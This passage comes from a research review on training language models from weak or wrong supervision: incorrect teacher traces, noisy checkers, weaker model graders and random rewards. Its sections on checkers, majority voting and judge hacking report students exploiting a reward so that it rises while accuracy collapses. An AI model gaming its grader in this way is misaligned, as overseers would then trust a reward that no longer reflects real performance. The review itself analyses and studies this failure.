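In every pair, the student was much better after training on incorrect traces alone than before training. The paper's text says that the 7B student did better with incorrect traces than with all traces, but its table shows 43.8% for incorrect traces and 45.6% for all traces. Only the 14B student did better with incorrect traces, by 0.3 points.

An example from the paper shows how a wrong solution can be instructive. The task is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of at most ten sets, where each set is made from the numbers 1 to 10 and contains the set before it. In a sequence of *n* sets, each number either first appears in one of the *n* sets or never appears, which gives it *n* + 1 options. With ten numbers, there are (*n* + 1)¹⁰ sequences of length *n*, and the total is 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰.

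The weak teacher found this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0. The correct answer is 5. The untrained student gave each number three options whatever the sequence's length, wrote a short program with its supposed output, and answered 9. After training on the teacher's traces, the student used the teacher's method without the error and answered correctly.

Filtering by final answer would discard the teacher's solution to this problem, the reverse of a false positive, even though nearly all of its calculation is correct. But the team chose this single example, and other wrong solutions make mistakes from the beginning.

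Incorrect traces also did some harm when mixed with correct ones. On MATH, the 7B student reached 79.0% when trained on only the 1.5B teacher's correct traces, 71.2% on all of its traces and 70.2% on only the incorrect ones.

This difference almost disappeared with a stronger teacher. The 32B student scored 83.2% on MATH after training only on the 14B teacher's incorrect traces, compared with 83.8% after training on the correct ones and 82.2% after reinforcement learning. A good teacher's failed attempts probably contain many sound steps and show the student how to set out a solution just as well as its successful ones do.

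The correct and incorrect traces also come from different problems, because each teacher wrote only one trace per problem. The incorrect set contains the problems that the teacher failed, which tend to be harder, and the two sets differ in size. For the 14B teacher, the incorrect set may have been small but full of hard problems. A student could benefit from working on harder problems even if the answers are wrong, so these scores alone cannot separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of difficulty. Separating them would take both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so the teacher would have to attempt each problem more than once.

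## Training on solutions whose final answer is wrong

Yuan and colleagues' students improved even when every training trace ended in a wrong answer, but the design could not separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the harder problems. Other teams have trained models on wrong solutions with better controls, and their results help to show whether a student filters out a weak teacher's errors or copies them.

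Unusually, the researchers needed reference answers to find the wrong solutions. In nearly every case, the teacher was better at the task than the student, or the student learned from its own traces, so the teachers were not weak relative to their students, which is the sense that matters most.

### Correct and incorrect traces from the same teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran the largest comparison. Qwen3 4B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, attempted 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. A program judged 22,222 of the 48,000 traces correct and 25,778 incorrect. The team fine-tuned four students on each set separately and tested them on MATH, OlympiadBench, Minerva, AMC and AIME problems, with 16 attempts per question. The average scores over the five tests were:

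| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (base version) | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

The team calculated that training on incorrect traces gave the students 94.7% of the gain they got from correct traces. Correct traces did better with three of the four students. Llama scored 59.8% on 2,000 MATH problems after training on correct traces and 54.6% after training on incorrect ones, a difference too large to be chance. When the team repeated the experiment with a different training objective, correct traces did slightly better with all four students.

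The teacher solved 46% of the training problems, while the base version of the same 4B model solved 13%, so the 4B student was learning from a much better model. The same is probably true of the 7B and 8B students, although they are larger than the teacher. The low starting scores also exaggerate the gains somewhat, because the team sampled tokens with a good deal of randomness. This hurts base models in particular, and training on any consistent set of solutions would make their choices less erratic.

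### Sound steps in a wrong solution

One explanation is that most of a wrong solution is right. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine ways to do this. Google's Gemma 2 27B correctly split the problem into three cases (both mathematics courses, only algebra, only geometry). It then counted six ways to pick two of the other three courses, instead of three, and answered 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. In another attempt it counted some choices twice, missed others and reached 9 by luck. A filter on final answers would keep the second solution, even though the first has the better method.

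The team read ten incorrect traces from this model and found that six had only minor problems and four were wrong throughout. Ten traces give only a rough idea of the proportions, but Yu and colleagues also say that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct.

If the sound steps in a wrong solution are what help, solutions with no sound steps should do harm. Chandra and colleagues tested this by prompting Gemma 2 27B to write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems. One problem is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade, given that 32 gallons take 24 lemons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on mixtures of flawed and correct solutions.

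| Share of completely flawed solutions | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The same student scored 17% without training when its prompt contained four examples. Training on a mixture with 25% flawed solutions gave almost no improvement over that score, and training on one with 50% gave a lower score. Training on ordinary incorrect traces, which contain both right and wrong steps, gave 19%.

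Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found a much sharper threshold. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that scored higher on most of the tests. They replaced some of the digits in 4,618 correct traces with random digits and trained the student on the altered traces. Without training, the student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests.

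| Share of digits replaced | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| 20% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 64.2% |
| 70% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 2.7% |

Simple arithmetic helps explain how a model can learn from text in which 70% of the digits are random. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so the right digit appears in 30% + 7% = 37% of the places, while each of the nine wrong digits appears in only 7%. A student that favours the most likely digit will therefore usually write the right one. Similarly, in the earlier example with twelve wrong values, the right answer remained the most common because the wrong answers were scattered. When the team replaced every digit, all ten became equally likely, and the student could learn nothing about numbers except to write them at random.

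Random digits are therefore a milder error than a repeated mistake, as long as some of the original digits remain. In a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles, GPT-4o-mini also learned nothing from training on completely corrupted answers.

### Learning a way of working

Yu and colleagues favour a broader explanation, which they call the Behavioral Hypothesis. On this view, the student mainly learns problem-solving habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, keeping a long derivation going, and checking and trying again. It then applies these habits to knowledge it already has, so a wrong number in the training text matters little.

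Li and colleagues tested something similar by damaging the order of the steps and leaving the steps themselves intact. They used a Llama model to divide each correct trace into steps. They then shuffled a share of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces, but left the summary solution at the end of each trace unchanged. The student's average scores were:

| Change to the traces | One third of steps | Two thirds of steps | All steps |
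|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Shuffling two thirds of the steps removed nearly all of the benefit of training, and replacing two thirds of them made the student worse than before training. A student trained on 4,600 traces with wrong final answers but steps in their original order scored 63.1%, 3.2 points below one trained on correct traces. Most of that difference comes from three of the 30 AIME questions.

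The students copied the outward signs of careful reasoning in every case. After training on shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used such words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much text, but its accuracy fell.

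Li and colleagues' experiments support the conclusion that a student can learn from a coherent argument with mistakes in it, but learns little from correct fragments that do not follow from one another. Their summary, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", is too strong, because replacing every digit did more damage than any change to the order. Shuffling also affects more than style, since a proof with its steps out of order is no longer valid.

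Two experiments by Yu and colleagues support the idea that the student learns habits more than facts about particular problems. In the first, they fine-tuned each student on many traces for only the problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, which were 444 problems for Qwen3 8B and 643 for Qwen3 14B. This improved test scores nearly as much as fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. In the second, they trained on science questions and tested on mathematics. The average mathematics score of Qwen3 4B rose from 19.1% to 44.6% with correct traces and 43.7% with incorrect ones, slightly more than it had gained from mathematics traces.

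Scores over repeated attempts support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B got 6.9% of single attempts right, but it got at least one of 16 attempts right on 50.5% of the questions. After training on incorrect traces, the first figure rose to 25.9% and the second only to 56.1%. Some of the occasional successes were probably lucky guesses, but training seems mostly to have made the student solve more often the questions it could already solve occasionally. This fits the explanation that Burns and colleagues favour for weak-to-strong gains in general.

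The explanation works less well when the student lacks the skill. Chandra and colleagues tested this case with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 50, 42, 63 and 86 can make 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. Three small models solved none of the test puzzles without examples in the prompt. The team then trained them on either 7,131 incorrect or 7,131 correct solutions from Gemma 2 27B.

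| Student | Four examples in the prompt | Incorrect solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 18% | 34% |

Training on incorrect solutions helped, but training on correct ones led to about twice the score. The team had kept only incorrect solutions that followed the puzzle's rules, so the students could learn from them what a permitted answer looks like. But the students were much better at finding the right combination when the examples had found it.

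### Text that resembles the student's own

Chandra and colleagues emphasise an explanation that Yang and colleagues had already suggested, the resemblance between the training text and the student's own writing. Their main evidence is that incorrect solutions from a model often made better training material than correct solutions from people. On GSM8K, they used 594 solutions of each kind, and on MATH several thousand. These were the students' best test scores during training:

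| Student and test | Four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Incorrect model solutions | Correct model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |

The GSM8K results are convincing. Llama scored 20 points higher after training on a model's wrong solutions than after training on correct human ones, which gave no improvement over a prompt with four examples. The MATH results are much weaker. The team picked the best score on the test itself, which favours the run whose scores fluctuate most. Averaged over the whole of training, Llama scored 15% on MATH with wrong model solutions and 17% with human ones. On GSM8K, the wrong model solutions still led after averaging, with 49% compared with 25%.

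Human solutions to math problems are often terse, which may explain part of the gap. When Li and colleagues trained their 32B student on short solutions from a public dataset, its MATH score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas training on long traces raised it to 89.2%.

To test resemblance more directly, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Gemma 2 9B scored 30% on MATH after training on the originals and 37% after training on the paraphrases, compared with 32% for incorrect model-written solutions and 34% for correct ones. Resemblance may not explain all of the gain from paraphrasing. In the paper's example, the paraphrase ends with the final-answer phrase that the prompt requires, and the human solution doesn't, so the paraphrases may also have taught the student to end its answers in the required format.

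Resemblance to the student's own writing cannot fully explain these results. The student's starting loss, which measures how unlikely a text was under the model before training, was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for correct model solutions and 0.59 for the completely flawed ones. The flawed solutions were thus about as close to the student's own writing as the correct ones, yet they did the most harm. Gemma 2 2B also scored only 15% after training on its own incorrect solutions, compared with 19% after training on the 27B model's, even though its own solutions should resemble its writing most closely. A student seems to learn familiar text more readily, whether or not the text is useful.

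### What a filter throws away

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hint Tuning* that filtering out wrong answers also removes hard problems, and that losing those problems can do more harm than keeping the errors. They wanted to train reasoning models to write shorter traces. They had a model write traces for 1,000 problems, then cut each trace down to the part that a plain instruction-trained model needed to solve the problem. A model fine-tuned on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT, the Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament. When fine-tuned on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

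Fan and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set, compared with 8,300 in the filtered set. They conclude that the filter removed the long, exploratory attempts at hard problems.

This is weak evidence. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two questions on AIME and six on HMMT. The two sets differ in size as well as correctness, and separating those effects would have required a third run on 421 randomly chosen traces. The model scored 73.3% on AIME before any fine-tuning, so both versions made it considerably worse there. Its starting scores also match those of the 4B Qwen3 model in the paper's main results, where the full method scored 32.7% on HMMT, averaged over 16 responses per problem. That is almost the same as the filtered set's score in the smaller comparison. The paper's formula for a training example also puts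 the correct answer at the end of each one, so it is unclear whether the "incorrect" traces taught any wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 512 correct traces, and its average score was 20.4%. Adding 2,560 incorrect traces raised the score to 26.4%, about what the model reached with 22,222 correct traces and fewer passes over the data. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. A developer with few correct solutions from a competent teacher might therefore do better to train on the wrong ones too.

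Losing hard problems seems to matter less, at least with this teacher. Students trained only on problems they could already solve did almost as well as those trained on a random selection. When the total number of traces was roughly the same, students trained on 500 different problems also did as well as those trained on 16,000. Bansal and colleagues found that covering more problems helped, but their students had far fewer solutions to learn from.

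### Errors that a student can reproduce

The experiments so far involve different kinds of errors, and students may not treat them all alike. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, offer a mathematical account of which ones a student inherits. In the simplest case, the student can represent only certain patterns, and the teacher's error divides into two parts. The student reproduces the part that fits its patterns (call it *I*) and filters out the part that does not (*F*). If *A* is the error that would remain even if the student learned from perfect labels, then

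$$\text{teacher's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I$$

where all errors are mean squared errors. The student is better than its teacher exactly when *F* is larger than *A*, which means that it must filter out more than it gets wrong by its own limitations.

Li and Cai describe two situations in which the teachers' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a student with *A* = 2 and a teacher whose error has one part of size 4 and one of size 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the teacher's. If it inherits only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse. Measuring the teacher's accuracy would not reveal which case applies.

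For mathematical reasoning, this suggests that a teacher's repeated mistakes are more harmful than its scattered ones, because a student can learn them as a rule. The comparison is loose because Li and Cai's results cover students whose output depends linearly on the labels, and their experiments use synthetic data, not language models. In their simplest case, a student that can represent more patterns inherits at least as much of the teacher's error as one that can represent fewer, whereas Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes. Pre-training is a likely reason for the difference, since a pre-trained language model already tends toward certain answers before it sees the teacher's labels, while the student in the theory starts from zero.

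Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot determine whether a student will improve on its teacher. They construct two cases that look identical to a developer who has no known answers, but training the student on a given teacher's labels helps in one and does harm in the other. A limited number of known answers can tell the cases apart, and the number needed depends on how much the available information leaves uncertain. In one of their simulations, the correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors were unstructured and 0.34 when the errors followed a pattern.

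### Tolerating errors and discarding them

A student that improves after training on wrong solutions has tolerated the errors in them. The claim that it discards errors is stronger, because it means the student does not repeat the mistakes it was trained on. Most of the experiments cannot show this because they test the student on new problems.

Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on the training problems. It solved 13.1% of them before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect traces and 36.4% after training on correct ones. If the student had memorised the teacher's wrong answers, its score should have dropped. It also could not have learned the right answer as the most common one among scattered errors, because the incorrect set never contains the right answer to a problem. The student must have worked out the right answer itself, at least on the problems it newly solved.

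This is the best evidence that students discard some errors, but the accuracy figures do not show whether the student's remaining wrong answers matched the teacher's. The student also made only three passes over the data and often saw several different wrong answers to the same problem, so it had little chance to memorise any of them. A harder test would use problems on which the teacher gives the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts.

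The value of removing wrong solutions therefore depends mostly on the teacher. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, where the teacher's wrong solutions were nearly right, removing them changed the score by between −0.4 and +2.5 points. With a teacher like that, skipping the filter seems reasonable if reference answers are expensive. A much weaker teacher is likely to write solutions more like the flawed ones that lowered Gemma's score. Whether training helps at all can then depend on the filter, as it did with Yuan and colleagues' 0.5B teacher.

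## Reinforcement learning with scarce, noisy or self-made rewards

A student trained on a teacher's written solutions has a lot to learn from, but it can also copy the teacher's mistakes. A weak supervisor may only be able to judge whether an answer is right, and reinforcement learning can use that judgment as the reward. The student then writes every solution itself, so it cannot pick up a teacher's faulty steps, but training makes it produce more of whatever the supervisor judges to be right.

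### What wrong verdicts do to training

Suppose a checker passes wrong answers at a rate *f* and fails right answers at a rate *n*. On average, a right answer earns 1 − *n* and a wrong one earns *f*. The gap between them is

$$(1 - n) - f = 1 - n - f$$

If the student is right with probability *p*, its average reward is

$$p(1-n) + (1-p)f = f + p(1 - n - f)$$

so each gain in accuracy raises the reward in proportion to the gap. With *f* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.2, the gap is 0.7. If a student makes ten attempts and gets five right, this checker rewards on average four of the right ones and half of a wrong one. Learning is slower than with a perfect checker, whose gap is 1, but it goes in the same direction. The gap disappears when *n* and *f* add up to 1, as they do if the checker tosses a coin. Beyond that point it is negative, and training makes the student worse.

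This calculation assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on the answer's content. A second checker could have the same two error rates, again failing a fifth of right answers, but pass only one kind of wrong answer, such as solutions that end with a confident claim to have verified the result. At the start, this kind makes up a tenth of the student's wrong answers. These answers always pass, so they earn a reward of 1, while right answers earn 0.8 on average.

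In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of answer *k* after a training time *t* depends on its starting share and its average reward *r*:

$$\text{share}_k(t) \propto \text{share}_k(0)\, e^{r_k t}$$

A student that starts with half its answers right then develops as follows.

| Training time | Right answers, first checker | Right answers, second checker | Wrong answers that always pass, second checker | Average reward, second checker |
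|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 94% | 79% | 18% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 57% | 42% | 0.88 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 15% | 85% | 0.97 |

With the second checker, the student improves at first because the checker catches most of its mistakes. Later, a wrong answer that the checker always accepts replaces the right ones, while the average reward keeps rising. A developer without reference answers would see only the rising reward.

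False rejections matter as much as false passes here. If the checker never failed a right answer, right answers and the wrong answers that always pass would both earn 1, and the wrong ones would level off at about 9% of answers instead of taking over. Any kind of wrong answer that passes more often than right answers do can take over, but only if the student sometimes writes it, since reinforcement learning cannot reward what the student never tries.

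### Three weak signals, tested on Qwen and Llama models

Rahman, Shen and colleagues ran the broadest experiments on this question in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They weakened the supervision in three ways: very few training problems, reference answers that were often wrong, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs. They trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion, and the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-Math was pre-trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. The training problems came from mathematics, science and a set of generated graph puzzles, a type rare in pre-training text.

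All three settings required reference answers to select the training problems. Before training, each model attempted every problem 16 times, and the team kept only the problems that the model solved at least once but not every time.

In the first setting, the team trained on as few as eight problems and noted when the training reward reached 99% of its maximum. After that, the model has little left to learn from the reward.

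| Model, trained on eight mathematics problems | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55 | 10.8 points |

The Qwen models improved about as much with eight mathematics problems as with 2,048. Llama earned nearly full reward much sooner, but improved substantially on the tests only with at least 512 problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long climb in reward predicts success. The contrast between Qwen and Llama supports this, but the comparison between the two Qwen models is less clear. The Math version's reward climbed for longer, and it gained more on a set of difficult science questions (10.5 points compared with 7.0), but not on MATH. An appendix to the paper gives the general model's gain on MATH as 42.6 points.

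In the second setting, the team replaced the reference answers for a share of the 2,048 problems. For each one, they sampled 96 attempts from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the new reference. This is harsher than random error because the model gets a reward of 1 for its most common mistake and 0 for the right answer.

When up to 30% of the references were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. At 50%, results got worse for Llama on mathematics and science and for Qwen on the graph puzzles. But Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong references.

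A model can still learn when most rewards go to mistakes, because it cannot tell which problems have a wrong reference answer. A sound method earns a reward on every problem with a correct reference answer, while a mistake earns one only if the student remembers the individual problem or makes the same kind of mistake throughout. Llama seems to have remembered individual problems. Its training reward on mathematics was almost the same at every noise level, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

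In the third setting, the team tried two rewards computed from the model's own outputs. With majority voting, the model answered each problem 16 times, and attempts that matched the most common answer received a reward of 1. With self-certainty, the reward rose as the model concentrated more of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Self-certainty eventually ruined performance in every case. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, on mathematics and science.

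The failure of majority voting is a real example of the takeover in the table above. Majority voting always gives a reward of 1 to an answer that every attempt shares, but it rewards a right answer only if that answer is the most common. Qwen2.5 3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its attempts converged on a single answer. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. For one, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0 and received full reward.

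### Reasoning that supports its own answer

Rahman and colleagues first suspected that the failing models had stopped trying different approaches. They used GPT-4o to group each model's attempts by type of reasoning, and found that Llama's attempts on the mathematics training problems were more varied than Qwen's.

They then measured what they call reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model classified each attempt as aligned if its steps justify its answer, partially aligned if they head towards the answer but leave substantial gaps, and misaligned if they contradict the answer or the answer appears without support. An attempt with a wrong answer can be aligned, since the classification depends only on whether the answer follows from the steps. Each measurement covered 16 attempts at each of eight problems.

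In mathematics, Llama had a much smaller share of aligned responses among its correct answers than the Qwen models did, which could explain why its reward rose quickly. A model that can reach an answer without the steps that lead to it can raise its reward during training by memorizing the answers to particular problems. If its answers depend on its steps, it has to improve those steps to raise its reward, and better steps also help on new problems.

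The evidence for faithfulness as a predictor is thinner than the paper's summary suggests. Faithfulness separated the models clearly only in mathematics. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers were aligned, and on the graph puzzles Llama and Qwen2.5-Math had similar shares. The team therefore combined the two measures by counting variety only among aligned attempts. The combined measure was highest for the best learner in all three subjects, but the comparison covers only a handful of models. Two other models agreed fairly well with o3's classes in a check of only 16 outputs from one Qwen model.

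### Repairing Llama 3.2 3B before reinforcement learning

The team then tested the explanation by changing a model that had failed. They made four copies of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and first trained two of them on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They fine-tuned one copy from each pair on full reasoning traces for 43,500 mathematics problems, and the other on only the final written solutions to the same problems. All four copies and the instruction-trained version then went through reinforcement learning in separate runs with eight training problems, with 70% wrong reference answers, and with rewards from majority voting.

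| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong references | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained version | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Extra text, then solutions only | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Extra text, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

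Fine-tuning on traces also increased the share of aligned attempts and kept reward rising for longer, as the explanation predicts. Training on more mathematical text without traces achieved little, so more training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The model became robust to wrong references only when it was trained on both the traces and the 52 billion tokens.

The experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause, because fine-tuning on thousands of long solutions also changes other things, such as how long the model works on a problem and how often it is right. The repair also depended on strong supervision, since much stronger models wrote the OpenThoughts traces and the team kept only those with correct final answers. It is therefore more useful to a developer who has many solved problems of moderate difficulty and weak rewards for harder ones than to someone who has weak supervision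 from the start.

### Weaker models as graders

In these experiments, a program compared each answer with a reference or with the model's other answers. A language model could act as the grader instead, and it could be worse at the task than the student. (A small model can also supply rewards through its token probabilities, without giving a verdict.)

*RLSR* (2025) reports the clearest success. It used GPT-4o to grade a 7B Qwen2.5 student that had already learned from a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, the student scored 50% before reinforcement learning and GPT-4o scored 42%. After reinforcement learning with GPT-4o's verdicts, the student averaged 67% on the validation problems and was still improving when training ended.

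The student therefore seems to have learned the task, not just how to get high scores from the grader. Integrals are a favourable case because they are often much easier to check than to solve. Differentiating a proposed antiderivative should return the original function, so a model that cannot find the answer may still recognise it. GPT-4o was also weaker than its student only on this contest, as it was a far more general model. *RLSR* reports that small graders needed carefully written prompts to keep students from exploiting them, while a larger one was harder to exploit.

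Unlike *RLSR*, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that students trained with reinforcement learning easily learned to exploit the weaknesses of language models that graded mathematics from a prompt alone, without examples. The paper therefore warns against using such graders as rewards.

The difficulty of the problems also affects how well a grader's reward works. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) replaced the answer key with 27B graders, and their reward worked as well as the key over the full set of MATH training problems. The researchers then selected 1,758 problems that the untrained student solved at most three times in eight attempts, and trained new students on these for 50 steps. The student trained with the graders' reward improved, but less than the one trained with the key. Graders probably make more errors on such problems, which narrows the gap in reward between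 right and wrong answers where the student most needs guidance.

The same study tested whether the graders found real mistakes by having the student restart 800 failed solutions, both just before and just after the step the grader had flagged. With an ordinary grader, the student reached the right answer 10.6% of the time when it restarted before the flagged step and 6.1% when it restarted after it. The flagged steps therefore made a right answer somewhat less likely, although going back a step in a failed solution would probably help somewhat wherever the mistake was.

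A developer could also try to train a better grader from weaker ones. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models to score each step of a solution on whether it is correct and on how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. They began with two graders of 7 billion parameters each, one trained on steps that people had labelled and the other on labels that a program had derived from known final answers. These two graders then labelled a large set of solutions, and the team used the labels to train new graders with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

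| Grader | Finding the first wrong step (average F1) | MATH problems solved by choosing among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First two 7B graders, scores multiplied | 63.0% | 49.8% |
| New 7B grader | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| New 72B grader | 67.5% | 56.2% |

F1 is high only if the grader both finds errors and recognises error-free solutions. For the second column, a Mistral 7B model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the grader's top choice counted as the answer.

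The 72B model did better than the weaker models that produced its labels, and Wu, Song and colleagues compare this to the 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues. But Wu and Song's team didn't train a 72B grader directly on the original labels, so there is no strong ceiling from which to calculate the performance gap recovered. The 72B model also beat the 7B version by only two points on finding errors and 18 problems out of 500 on MATH.

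The teachers were also better than the student at this task before the student was trained. When prompted to find errors, an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5%, well below the 63.0% of the two small graders combined. The 72B model was larger, but it learned grading from two specialists whose advantage came from reference answers and human labels.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains from training on coin-toss rewards, which should teach nothing because right and wrong answers get the same reward on average. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which scored 49.4% on the 500-problem MATH test before training.

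| Reward | Gain on MATH |
|---|---|
| Matches the reference answer | 29.1 points |
| Matches the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random, half the time | 21.4 points |
| Contains any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from reference answers. Rewarding an attempt with a probability of 0.3, 0.7 or even 0.001 also worked. With Llama and OLMo2, the random and incorrect rewards mostly had no effect or lowered the scores.

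Part of the explanation is the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most of these experiments use. It compares each attempt with the average of its group, then raises or lowers the probabilities of the attempt's tokens. To keep training stable, it clips large changes. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by about 20% since the attempts were written, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction.

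Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that clipping can cause random rewards to make an already likely token more likely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Past either limit, only pushes back towards 0.5 still count, and the random pushes up and down cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only downward pushes are ever clipped, so on balance the token becomes more likely.

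Random rewards therefore strengthen what a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, for example, often wrote Python code in its answers and made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training and over 95% after training on random rewards. The habit was useful, since 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. When Shao and colleagues turned off the clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

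Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more generally to results of this kind and ask for the baseline that Yang and colleagues used, the untrained model with a few examples in its prompt.

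Rahman and colleagues' results don't depend on clipping, because their models made only one update per batch of attempts, before any probability could drift. Something else must explain why Qwen tolerates wrong references. Training on a wrong reference may still teach the model to finish its solution and state an answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 3.0% on MATH before training in Shao and colleagues' tests, so a model like this can gain many points without learning any mathematics.

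### Test problems that Qwen had already seen

Memorized test problems may account for another part of the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the beginning of a test problem and had them continue it. One MATH problem is to count the integers *n* > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5 7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and answered it correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

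The next table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva (272) | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH problems when shown only 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench problems, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's pre-training data included many of the MATH problems, probably with their solutions.

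The gains from random rewards follow a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's pre-training cutoff, rewards that ignored the reference answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly did better. Each contest has only 30 problems, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

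For a cleaner test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, with five or ten calculation steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on 700 of each. Since the answers often have many decimals, they gave partial credit for coming close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

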